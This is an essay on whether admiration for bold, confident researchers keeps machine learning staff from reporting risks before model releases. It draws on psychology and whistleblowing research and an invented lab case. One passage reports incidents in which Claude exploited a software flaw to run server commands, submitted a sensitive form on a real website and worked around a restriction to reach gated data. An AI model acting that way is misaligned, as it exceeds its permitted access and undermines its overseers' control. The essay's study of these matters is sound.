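# Prestige for boldness and the reporting of risks in machine learning research teams

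## The claim and the terms it needs

Machine learning researchers, who build computer systems that learn from data, are usually the first to find out that a system can do something dangerous or that an experiment on it went wrong. Whether anyone else finds out depends largely on whether they speak up. One hypothesis is that some stay quiet to keep their colleagues' respect. In some teams, colleagues admire people who make confident claims and take large bets, and anyone who raises a doubt may look timid or second-rate. If this keeps researchers quiet, companies may release powerful AI models without learning about problems their own staff have found. Psychologists, doctors and engineers have tested parts of this hypothesis in hospitals, cockpits and offices. There is little direct evidence, so judging the hypothesis depends heavily on how well those findings apply to AI companies.

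### An invented case

Suppose a junior researcher, Ines, joined a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) eight months ago. Two days before her team's new model is released, she reads the results of an overnight test in which the model tries to break into a simulated company network. Earlier versions always got stuck halfway, but this one took over the whole network in two of twenty runs. She thinks someone may have made the test too easy by leaving a password in a file the model could read, but checking would take three days.

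Ines's team leader, Tomas, made his name by insisting on an expensive project that most colleagues expected to fail, and it worked. On Monday he told the whole company that the new model was ready. Last spring another researcher asked for a week's delay over a data problem that turned out to be harmless, and people still joke about it. Ines writes one line in the test log about the two runs and goes home without mentioning them to anyone.

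Status is the respect, prominence and influence that a person has in the eyes of a group. Tomas has plenty and Ines has little. His status is prestige, which people give freely to someone whose skill or achievement they admire. A manager who got his way by shouting would also have status, but through intimidation. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) traced prestige to learning. They argued that evolution favored people who could identify and copy the most successful members of a group, and who flattered those members to stay close to them. Ines is in a similar position because she is learning her trade from Tomas. If she annoys him, she could lose a teacher as well as a good review.

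Boldness here means what colleagues see as confident claims, large bets and readiness to proceed under uncertainty. It is not a fault in itself, and Tomas's bet did pay off. Overconfidence, by contrast, means overestimating one's own ability or knowledge. Colleagues who watch someone place a large bet often cannot tell whether they are seeing boldness or overconfidence.

Risk disclosure means telling someone who can act that a system may be dangerous or that a result may be wrong. Ines's line in the log counts as disclosure only if someone with some power over the release reads it. Voice means raising a concern, suggestion or error at work, and silence means knowingly withholding one. If Ines had never opened the results, she would not have been silent in this sense, because she would not have known what they showed.

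Much of the research uses a narrower sense of voice. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defined upward voice as what employees voluntarily tell someone in a higher position. Morrison's 2022 review of 158 papers also left out talk that stays among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Employee Voice and Silence*. The usual survey scales do not cover misconduct or fraud either. Findings about voice may therefore be more accurate for people who suggest a better rota than for people who want to delay a product.

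Silence is also more than the absence of voice. The same summary describes a meta-analysis and a six-month study of employees by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021). They found that voice depended most on whether people thought speaking would have an effect, while silence depended most on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. Ines might keep quiet for either reason, and each would need a different remedy.

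Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, introduced psychological safety as a property of teams, a belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Psych Safety's summary of the paper, which has the same title, distinguishes psychological safety from cohesion, which can itself suppress disagreement. Tomas's team may be friendly enough to eat lunch together every day and still be a bad place to admit a doubt. Jones, Cravens and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating psychological safety in science and research teams*, argue that scientists who work across disciplines and institutions need psychological safety, but concede that the behaviors that produce it are hard to specify.

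### Where a problem first shows, and who could hear of it

A machine learning research team trains models, tests them, writes up the results and helps decide what to release. In a training run, the team feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Evaluations are the tests that follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, whether it could stand in for the company's own researchers, and how well it attacks computer systems. A release decision covers whether to release a model and which safety standard to apply to it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it put them under different safety standards.

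Problems tend to appear first in places few people look, such as transcripts, logs or spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from tests and everyday internal use in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company briefed the White House, notified the government agencies involved and published an account. But a published account can only cover problems that somebody passed on, so it cannot show how many others went unreported by the first person who saw them.

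Ines may have found a dangerous capability or a flawed experiment. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out several as thresholds, including the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Reporting a dangerous capability could delay a launch, whereas reporting a flawed experiment could invalidate a result and usually embarrasses the colleague who produced it. The two can overlap, because a flaw in an evaluation can hide a dangerous capability. For example, a test with too short a time limit would make the model look safer than it is, while a leaked password would make it look more dangerous.

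Teams with a written policy still have to use judgment. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Where the rules are open to interpretation, a team may give a confident colleague's reading more weight than it deserves.

Who hears the warning matters as much as its content. A teammate could help Ines check the network but could not stop the release. Tomas could stop it, but he has just promised it to the company. The board is above him, and regulators and the public are outside the company. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Half first reported to someone inside the organization, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. At least 90% also had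 full knowledge of the wrongdoing, which is far more than anyone could learn from two odd runs out of twenty.

California law protects some employees who report to certain of these listeners. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who report certain dangers. The text on FindLaw protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list newspapers or the public. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's frontier AI rules. Ines may not have reasonable cause yet. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law is unclear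 about which employees it covers.

A protected channel is a route for reporting concerns that comes with rules against retaliation. Some internal routes have no such rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for speak-up culture because, in it, the developer invites any employee to raise concerns but promises neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

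People have used the public route anyway. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter in which current and former lab employees asked for a right to warn. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a researcher who announced his resignation on social media over fears of human extinction.

### The four links

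The claim has several steps, each leading to the next. When a group rewards boldness, its members expect to be worse off if they report risks. More of them then stay silent, and people discount the warnings that do come. Eventually someone makes a decision without information about the risks. Each step could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that a group rewards boldness, a researcher would have to separate boldness from skill, because Tomas's colleagues may admire him for being right. A good study would hold competence fixed and vary how confident people sound or how much they stake. It would support the claim if the bolder people still gained more respect, more computing budget or faster promotion. Psychologists have run roughly this kind of experiment on status, but seldom with machine learning researchers. The claim would fail if the advantage disappeared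 once colleagues learned how the bets turned out, or if teams gave just as much respect to the person who catches errors.

What matters here is the loss Ines expects if she speaks, whether or not she is right. If the hypothesis holds, people with the same worry should speak less often in teams that they believe admire boldness, and the loss they fear should be a loss of respect. Beri and Baker come close to measuring this. In 47% to 77% of their cases, the whistleblower stood to lose social status by reporting (the range is wide because the record was often unclear), and they found only one person who clearly hoped to gain it. But their sample contains only people who spoke, so the figures show that the obstacle is common without showing that it stops people. Evidence that colleagues think more of those who raise problems would count against this part of the chain.

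Silence can spread through pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately doubt something but each wrongly thinks the others do not. Suppose, as an illustration, that each person who sees a bad result has an 80% chance of reporting it, and that a culture of boldness lowers this to 60%. If only Ines has seen the result, the chance that nobody reports it rises from 20% to 40%. If five people have seen it and decide independently, the chance rises from about 0.03% to about 1%, which is still small. But if the five influence one another, they behave more like one person, and the team loses most of the protection of having five witnesses. An anonymous survey that found far more doubt than people voice in meetings would support this link, and one that found about the same amount would weaken it.

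Discounting can happen even when nobody is silent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that the bank was exposed to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that brought it down. To detect discounting in a lab, someone would need to compare the first written version of a warning with the version that reached the lab's leaders, and check whether identical warnings were discounted more when they came from junior staff.

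The clearest confirmation that unreported risks affect release decisions would be a record in which a team member knew a fact, the people who approved the release did not, and they would have chosen differently had they known. The link would break if the information reached them, whether or not it changed anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows information changing an assessment. It raises the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and cites recent incident disclosures as the reason. Kroll and colleagues describe a case in which warnings did not change the outcome. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, a few engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from deciding the matter. Kroll and colleagues conclude that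 dissenters need standing and real influence over decisions as well as permission to speak. Where dissenters lack influence, better reporting alone would not fix much.

### Other reasons to stay quiet

Researchers' silence about risks would not prove that prestige is the cause, since money is an obvious alternative. An employee who holds shares loses money if a launch is delayed, and Beri and Baker point out that people who report on AI companies may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. They cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In their sample, worry about harm to the organization clearly deterred only two of thirty people, but few of those cases come from organizations resembling a company that pays researchers largely in stock. If pay is the cause, researchers with larger shareholdings should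 be more likely to stay silent, and they should become more willing to speak up once they have sold their shares.

Confidentiality agreements can explain why a researcher does not go to a journalist, but they are a poor explanation for why Ines does not tell Tomas, since no such agreement would stop her. SB 53 also now bars frontier developers from using contracts that prevent covered employees from making the disclosures the law protects.

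Competition between labs affects both managers and junior researchers. Anthropic describes it as a collective action problem, in which one developer pausing while others continued could leave the world less safe. A researcher who accepts that argument may see a delay as useless or even harmful, regardless of whom her team admires, and so stay silent about a risk. This kind of silence should become more common in every team when a rival is about to launch.

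People may also stay silent because they believe nothing will change, which was a deterrent in 40% to 83% of Beri and Baker's cases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some lab staff expect executives to put profits before safety. This explanation only partly competes with the one based on prestige. If Ines thinks a warning is pointless because Tomas never listens to junior people, her pessimism comes from the status order, but not if she thinks it is pointless because the company needs the revenue. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to ask people why they expect to have no effect.

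Finally, some people say nothing because they see no danger. Experts disagree about which AI risks are real. Kroll and colleagues, who take the hazards of present systems seriously, reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI and argue that these questions draw attention away from the systems in use. A researcher who shares that view and says nothing about an alarming result is not silent in the sense defined above, because she is not withholding a concern. Anyone who counts missing warnings without asking what people privately believed will mistake this kind of disagreement for fear.

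All of these causes can affect the same person at once. The most useful comparison would probably be between teams in one company whose members have similar shares and contracts and face the same competitors, but admire different people. Even then, cautious people may avoid working for someone like Tomas, so a difference between the teams could reflect who joined them.

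## Why groups give status to confidence and daring

Psychologists use status-enhancement theory to explain why groups might reward boldness. People can't directly see how competent someone else is, so they have to guess from what they can see. Tomas's colleagues see how he talks in meetings, how he takes bad news and, perhaps once a year, whether one of his projects works. They tend to take confidence as a sign of ability, and they give more respect and more say to people they think are able. If Henrich and Gil-White are right that prestige goes to people worth learning from, a newcomer like Ines has to guess early, because she must choose whom to copy long before she knows who is best.

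Guessing people's ability from their confidence is reasonable where able people are more confident, but often they are not. In *The social transmission of overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021) asked students to judge strangers' personalities from photographs and then estimate how they ranked against other students. The correlation between estimated and actual rank was 0.02, so an observer could learn almost nothing about a student's skill from that student's confidence. People who sincerely overrate themselves show the same signs of confidence as able people, without having to pretend, and may get the same respect.

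### Measuring overconfidence and its rewards

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, tested the link between overconfidence and status in six studies. In the first three, overconfident people gained higher status in both brief and longer-lasting groups. The fourth study looked at why and found that overconfident people behaved in ways that made them seem competent. They spoke first, dominated the conversation and showed little deference to others. The last two studies found that wanting status makes people more overconfident.

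In the first study, 76 students in 38 pairs placed 15 cities on a map. The researchers needed to measure how much each student overestimated their own performance. The difference between a student's estimated and actual rank depends heavily on skill, because someone near the bottom has a lot of room to overestimate and someone near the top has hardly any. If the researchers had used that difference, they could have confused the effects of overconfidence with the effects of being bad at geography.

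They used a regression residual instead. They found the straight line that best predicted students' estimated ranks from their actual ranks, and then measured how far each student's estimate lay above or below it:

overconfidence = estimated rank − (a + b × actual rank)

The intercept of the line is a and the slope is b. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a is 50 and b is 0.2. A student at the 20th percentile who guesses 74 has a residual of 20, because the line predicts 54. A student at the 80th percentile who guesses 86 also has a residual of 20, because the line predicts 66. The simple differences between guess and actual percentile are 54 and 6. Measured by the residual, the two students are equally overconfident, because each guessed 20 points higher than is usual for someone with that score.

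This comes close to separating boldness from skill, as testing the hypothesis requires, because it compares people whose measured skill is the same. But a positive residual means that someone is more confident than others who did equally well, which doesn't necessarily make them wrong. In a group where most people underrated themselves, a student who judged their own skill accurately could count as overconfident. A short map test also leaves out other abilities that a partner might notice and fairly admire, such as being easy to work with.

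### What happens when colleagues see the results

Being unable to see competence may not be the only reason people give status to confidence. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) reports three studies, some of which measured the overconfidence people naturally showed in groups, while others manipulated it through tone of voice and posture. Confident people got higher status at first. After participants received clear, objective information about how everyone had performed, they still did not rank the overconfident people below those who had judged themselves accurately.

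Other experiments, however, had found that overconfidence can count against people. Witnesses who were sure of a memory and turned out to be wrong became less believable about their other memories. Job applicants who exaggerated a crucial skill lost out to more modest applicants with the same skill. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that the people who were penalized had expressed their confidence in words, while those who were not had mostly shown it in how they spoke and sat. They suspected that people can more easily deny confidence they have conveyed only through their manner. A loud voice could mean that someone is 60% sure or 95% sure, and it may have nothing to do with the question.

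In their first experiment, 444 people recruited online practiced guessing emotions from photographs of faces, then chose either a confident man or a cautious man as a partner for a round with a chance to win $50. Half the participants read how each man thought he had scored in practice. The confident man believed he had beaten the vast majority of people, and the cautious man thought he was probably below average. The other half watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the men only talked about where they came from and similar matters. The confident man spread his arms over the neighboring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious man hunched forward and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both men had scored below average, and chose again.

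Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with women as candidates and then with students who met the candidates in person. The table shows the share of participants who preferred the confident person before and after they learned the results. It also covers two later experiments described below.

| Experiment | How the person showed confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, online | In words | 68% | 40% |
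| | In manner | 69% | 67% |
| Women, online | In words | 69% | 38% |
| | In manner | 71% | 66% |
| Men, in person or in writing | In words | 60% | 37% |
| | In manner | 66% | 65% |
| Men filmed at a tablet | In manner, during the task that was scored | 83% | 47% |
| | In manner, during an unrelated task | 77% | 63% |
| Business advisers | In words and manner, about specific decisions | 71% | 42% |
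| | In manner, about specific decisions | 83% | 45% |
| | In manner, with the sound off | 73% | 56% |

In the first experiment, the confident man's rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, fell nearly as much when he had only looked confident (from 4.12 to 2.82) as when he had boasted (from 4.39 to 2.80). Participants' choices differed between the spoken and unspoken versions largely because of how they rated the cautious man. His rating fell from 3.07 to 2.45 if he had merely looked timid, but stayed at 3.19 if he had said in advance that he probably did badly. The experiment with women gave much the same pattern. In the in-person experiment, where candidates turned out to be average rather than poor, the boaster's rating fell more than that of the man who had only looked confident, and the rating of the man who had doubted himself in words rose. People seem to give some credit for a doubt that someone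 stated clearly and that proved correct, but little for a hesitant manner.

That would be mildly encouraging for Ines, whose note in the test log is at least in words. But the cautious candidates doubted their own scores, which harmed nobody. Colleagues may judge someone differently for doubting a project on which Tomas has staked his reputation.

### Claims that can be checked and claims that cannot

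The experiments so far leave open whether words matter in themselves or only because they usually make claims that can prove false. Tenney and colleagues tested this by showing all participants the same videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one nodding briskly and the other hesitating. Some participants believed the men were doing the emotion task on which they would later be scored, while others believed the men were rating products. In the first group, the confident man lost his advantage once participants learned of his poor score, even though he had said nothing about how well he was doing. In the second group, most people still preferred him after learning the score.

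The experiment with business advisers had a similar result. Each adviser was right about one decision and badly wrong about another. Participants who could tell which decision an adviser had been confident about became less impressed with the adviser who had been sure about both, while participants who watched without sound rated the two men about equally. In another experiment, candidates who had done poorly claimed they had never been confident. People found this much more believable from a man who had only looked confident than from one who had boasted, with average ratings of 3.63 and 2.33 out of 6.

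Machine learning researchers make some claims that can be checked and others that can't. Someone with access to the model and the test can check the claim "This model solves 80% of the problems in the test", but there is no such check for "This approach is the future" or for how certain someone sounds when saying it. Tomas told the company that the model was "ready", a word vague enough to fit almost any result. If he had said that the model would never take over the simulated network, Ines's two runs would have contradicted him, provided that the test was sound.

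Tenney and colleagues point out that people can also protect themselves by attacking the credibility of whoever reports the error, for example by calling the test results inaccurate. In machine learning this defense is often available and sometimes correct. Ines hesitates because she thinks a leaked password may have spoiled the test. Tomas could dismiss the result for the same reason, and no one would be able to say that he was covering for himself.

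Even a checkable boast can be worth the risk. In the first experiment, 68% preferred the boaster while his score was unknown and 40% once it was known. If those odds were fixed, colleagues would prefer him to his cautious rival more than half the time, provided they caught him out less than about 64% of the time. This rough calculation assumes that each new audience is unaware of his earlier boasts. Boasting would be less attractive if colleagues remembered them, and more attractive on slow projects, where a researcher may get a promotion or a larger computing budget well before the results arrive.

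These findings probably apply better when people in a lab judge someone they barely know than when they judge a close colleague. The participants were students and online workers who judged strangers after a minute or less, with a small prize at stake. An executive who meets a researcher twice a year or a manager interviewing applicants is in a fairly similar position, but a teammate who has read someone's code for two years is not. Tenney and colleagues suggest that people may recognize overconfidence more easily in colleagues they know well. The experiments mainly measured how much participants wanted to work with someone or how good they thought that person was at the job, which are close to status but not the same as influence over a release.

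### How confidence spreads

A team can become confident if overconfidence spreads from person to person; rewarding confident individuals is not enough by itself. Cheng and colleagues start by observing that groups differ in overconfidence. They cite a study in which people working in banking and trading were more overconfident about their knowledge of finance than students preparing for the same careers. They also mention Enron, the energy company that collapsed after taking growing risks and breaking the law. A former employee recalled that people there thought they were smarter than everyone else.

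It was reasonable to expect that confidence would not spread from one person to another. Psychologists have often found that when one person acts assertively, the other defers, which saves them a fight over who is in charge. If self-assessment worked the same way, people with a confident partner would think less of themselves.

Cheng and colleagues had 104 students judge personalities from photographs on their own, then work on more photographs for 15 minutes in 52 pairs of strangers. Before and after working together, each student estimated how well they had done in the solo round, a score the pair work could not change. The partners' levels of overconfidence were not significantly correlated before the collaboration (−0.12), but afterwards the correlation was 0.32.

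The partners were matched at random, so the similarity could not come from confident people seeking each other out. A further analysis predicted each student's later overconfidence from their own starting level and their partner's. The coefficient was 0.51 for their own level and 0.15 for their partner's, so a partner who was ten percentile points more overconfident predicted a rise of about 1.5 points. The effect is small, but large enough to notice after 15 minutes. The partners might also have become more alike for some other reason, such as a pleasant conversation that cheered them both up.

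Five more experiments were designed to rule such things out. In one, researchers told participants how highly a partner had ranked themselves and how well that partner had actually done, and rewarded participants for judging their own rank accurately. Across the experiments, seeing an overconfident peer made people more overconfident. The effect lasted for days, carried over to unrelated tasks and spread to people who had no direct contact with the overconfident peer. Participants did not report noticing the effect, and they picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group.

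Similar self-assessments become a norm only when people also expect confidence of one another and think less of those who lack it. Similar self-assessments might still lead to such a norm. If new researchers copy a few prominent colleagues, confident talk becomes ordinary, and a person who gives a probability and two caveats starts to sound unsure. Cheng and colleagues did not try to establish why people copy, but they suggest that imitating prestigious people, following local custom and fearing disapproval may all contribute.

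Copying other people's confidence can keep risks from being reported. If Ines copies Tomas's confidence, she may look at the two runs and sincerely conclude that they mean nothing. A promise that nobody will punish her for speaking would not help, because she would have nothing to say. A team like this needs someone from outside to look at the evidence, and the finding about outsiders gives some hope that such a person would not easily pick up the team's confidence.

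### Promotion and reward in science

Scientists may reward confidence too, even though they have better tools than most people for exposing a wrong claim. Grant reviewers, for example, must judge applications before any results exist. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, analyzed tens of thousands of funded and unfunded applications to two American government agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. They counted words that advertise a project's originality or importance. Applications with a higher share of these words were up to twice as likely to be funded.

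This association could arise innocently, because people with more original ideas have better grounds for calling them original. The same researchers found that proposals with more promotional language tended to be more innovative. Applicants who know how to sell a project may also be better at planning one. So the study does not establish that adding promotional adjectives to a weak proposal would get it funded. The result fits the status-enhancement theory, in which confidence earns status because it carries some information, but it fits equally well with reviewers recognizing good ideas. The closest equivalent in a frontier lab is probably the internal competition for computing power, where researchers also have to argue for projects that have not yet produced anything. It is unknown whether confident pitches win there.

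The best-known evidence about what machine learning researchers admire is now historical. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted which qualities were presented as merits in each. Performance, generalization (working on new data), efficiency, novelty and building on past work were among the most common. About 15% of the papers explained how the project met a social need, and about 1% discussed possible negative effects.

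These papers came out before large language models were in general use and before AI companies began publishing long reports on the dangers of their own systems. Many also dealt with mathematical methods that had no obvious potential for harm. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often researchers mention harms today, but they suggest that many senior researchers built their reputations when the most admired papers almost never discussed harm. An author who left harm out of a paper may never have thought about it, which is different from hiding it.

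### Bold ideas, bold claims and bold releases

People who know machine learning may object that the field is not especially bold. Much of its research is judged on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems used to compare models. A reliable way to get a paper accepted is to change a working method a little and score slightly higher, while a researcher who spends two years on a strange idea may have nothing to publish. On this view, status goes to careful, incremental workers, and Tomas is an exception whom people remember because his gamble succeeded. The values that Birhane and her colleagues found give the objection some support. Performance and building on past work both favor small, measurable gains, although novelty was also on the list.

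This is a strong objection to the idea that machine learning rewards bold ideas. Betting a year and a large share of a team's computers on a method that most colleagues expect to fail is probably still a poor choice for most junior researchers. This kind of boldness also does the least to discourage people from reporting risks. If the method fails, the team loses time and money, and everyone eventually finds out. Someone making such a bet may even welcome bad news while there is still time to change course.

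A researcher who chooses a cautious project can still describe its results boldly. Anyone can check a benchmark score, and status-enhancement theory implies that confidence should count for less when everyone can see the score. But the interpretation of the score is much harder to check. A team might improve by two points on a set of logic puzzles and announce that its model can reason. To test whether the field rewards such claims, someone could compare papers that report similar gains with different degrees of confidence and see which authors get more citations and better jobs.

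Benchmark culture could also keep researchers quiet about flaws even if nobody admired boldness. A researcher whose reputation rests on a high score has a lot to lose if the test turns out to be flawed, however modestly she described the result. Her silence would come from the prestige given to achievement, so teaching people to admire caution would not remove her reason for it.

Release decisions differ from both, because much of the harm from a mistake falls on people outside the company. They are also hard to learn from. Suppose that releasing a model with an unexamined warning leads to serious harm one time in fifty. A leader who always goes ahead would have about an 82% chance of making ten such releases without serious harm, and colleagues could easily mistake that record for good judgment. The experiments on confidence varied how sure people seemed, with nothing at stake for anyone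 else, and none tested whether a person gains respect by proceeding when others want to stop. Tomas earned his status with a bold idea, and his colleagues may now be trusting him on a release, where his earlier success is much weaker evidence that he is right.

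## How a researcher weighs speaking against silence

If Ines tells Tomas about the two runs, she will be questioning a release that he has already promised and that her colleagues trust him to get right. She might prevent some harm, or she might embarrass herself. A simple model weighs these possibilities by multiplying what each is worth to her by its probability. She speaks when

pV + qG − (1 − q)L > 0

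Here p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, V is the value of that change to the researcher, and q is the chance that her colleagues end up thinking she was right. She gains status worth G if they do and loses status worth L if they don't. The value of staying silent is set at zero.

The numbers in this example are invented. Ines thinks there is a one in ten chance that Tomas would delay the release (p = 0.1), and a delay is worth 20 to her. She puts q at 0.3, the possible gain in status at 2 and the possible loss (L) at 8. The total is 2 + 0.6 − 5.6 = −3, so she keeps quiet. If nobody had joked about last spring's false alarm, L might be only 3. The total would then be +0.5, and she would speak. She would also speak if L stayed at 8 but Tomas had a record of acting on odd test results, because p would be 0.3 and the total +1. If three days of checking raised q to 0.7, the total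 would also be +1, but she doesn't have time to do that before the release in two days.

A norm of boldness raises L, because in a team that admires people who go ahead, someone who asks for an unnecessary delay looks timid as well as mistaken. Futility lowers p, so Ines may see no point in speaking even if she is not afraid of anyone.

V is the value of the change to Ines, so it includes strangers' losses only as far as she cares about them, although most of the harm from a bad release would fall on them. With the other numbers unchanged, V would have to exceed 50 before she spoke. The term q is the chance that colleagues think she was right, which may be much lower than the chance that she is right. If Tomas delays and engineers fix the weakness, nothing bad happens, and some people will conclude that she made a fuss. They may conclude the same if he goes ahead and the year passes quietly.

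Counting silence as zero also overrates it, because someone may later discover that Ines saw the results and blame her for hiding them. If she expects to lose more than 3 from that blame, speaking becomes the better choice even in the first example. This could explain her line in the test log, which partly protects her from blame without requiring her to contradict anyone.

### What employees say they fear

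The best-known evidence on why people withhold concerns comes from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003). They interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

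*"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, 2026), a request for junior AI safety staff to fill in a survey, distorts the 85% figure by citing it as the share of employees who withheld important information because they feared social consequences. The interviewers asked whether employees had *ever* withheld a concern, so someone who had raised 99 concerns and withheld one would count. The employees also gave many reasons besides social fear. The table shows how many mentioned each reason and where it would fit in the model. Most people gave more than one, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

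| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Own inexperience or short tenure | 32.5% | Lowers q and p |
| A bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | Raises L |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 30% | Raises L, lowers p |
| Damage to a relationship | 27.5% | Raises L |
| Futility | 25% | Lowers p |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | A further cost, besides lost status |
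| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% | Missing |
| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% | Raises L, lowers p |

Fear of a bad reputation was a common reason for silence, and the belief that speaking up would be futile was almost as common. Other research supports the role of futility. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness played a key part in silence.

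People do not always speak up when V is large. One man in finance told Milliken and colleagues that he felt "a moral imperative to act" when his firm was easing out a co-worker for no clear reason. He expected to be fired or fall out of favor if he objected, and he did nothing. Another man, at a nonprofit, said that staff there generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process, which is close to Ines's situation.

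Milliken and colleagues also suggest why L can be large. Someone known as a troublemaker loses her colleagues' trust and then their cooperation, so she does her job less well and loses more standing. Colleagues who think of Ines as a complainer will also be less likely to believe her next warning. A researcher who expects to see several worrying results in her career might reasonably save her credibility for the clearest one. If everyone does this, the early and ambiguous results go unreported. Milliken and colleagues describe this chain as speculation, and their interviews show only that employees believed parts of it.

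The sample was small and fairly young. The researchers also told people the subject in advance and recruited volunteers with a raffle for a restaurant voucher, so people with a story about staying silent may have been more eager to take part. But the researchers point out that MBA students probably like to see themselves as people who speak up, which would lead them to underreport silence. The figures are good evidence that ordinary professionals withhold concerns to protect their reputations, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI researchers do so.

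The labels people feared fit the boldness hypothesis rather badly. For L to rise as the hypothesis requires, colleagues must read a warning as a loss of nerve, but nobody in the published quotations worried about seeming timid. People worried about seeming like troublemakers, tattletales and complainers, or poor team players. In those firms the offense was being disagreeable, and a team that admires daring might forgive that more readily than an investment bank where, as one woman there put it, power came from seeming agreeable.

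### Unwritten rules and how accurate they are

Ines is new to the lab and has probably never seen anyone there stop a release, so she has to estimate p, q and L from hints, and partly from what she learned about bosses before she arrived. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people rely on in such cases. They interviewed employees at a large corporation and found that unexamined beliefs about when speaking is risky or improper made them reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used surveys to test how common these beliefs were elsewhere.

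*Implicit voice theories* (2012) describes five beliefs about speaking up to a boss, according to a blogger's summary. People assume that a boss identifies with existing practice and will take criticism of it personally. They think they need solid data or a solution before they speak. They think they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others, and they expect speaking up to hurt their careers. Together, these beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other factors explained.

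All five apply to Ines. Tomas has vouched for the model, so he may well take a report of a problem with it as criticism of him. Ines has only two odd runs to show him, which are neither solid data nor a solution. The quickest way to reach someone who could overrule him is to go over his head, and any delay would embarrass him in front of the whole company.

Some of these beliefs match how people react, so a manager can't simply correct them as mistakes. Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, reviewed 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up. In the studies they cover, managers felt more threatened when an employee raised an issue publicly rather than privately, and they liked employees less when they skipped a level of the hierarchy. Co-workers liked people who brought a solution more than those who only identified a problem.

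The belief that people need solid data before they speak up is probably the most harmful one in a lab. It is sensible for a proposal to change how meetings are scheduled, which can wait a month without loss. But an early sign of a dangerous capability is usually weak evidence, and the person who sees it may lack the time or computing power to strengthen it before the release. In the example, Ines would not speak until q reached 0.6. If everyone used that threshold, Tomas would never hear about a danger that his staff thought had a 50% chance of looking real to their colleagues, though he would surely want to.

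Timing makes this worse. Nieberle and Fladerer report that co-workers found early contributions more constructive, and saw speakers as more influential when the team was still generating ideas than when it was carrying one out. Evaluations come after training, when a team has spent most of its money and often announced a release date. Ines could not have spoken much earlier, because the model she is worried about did not exist.

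### How bosses treat people who challenge them

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, tested whether managers think less of people who challenge them. He separated challenging voice, which aims to change accepted practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. He ran two experiments and a survey, which covered 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for PR's summary, *Topic: Upward Communication*. Managers rated people who spoke in more challenging ways as worse performers and were less willing to back their ideas. Nieberle and Fladerer add that managers also saw challengers as less loyal and more threatening than people who used supportive voice.

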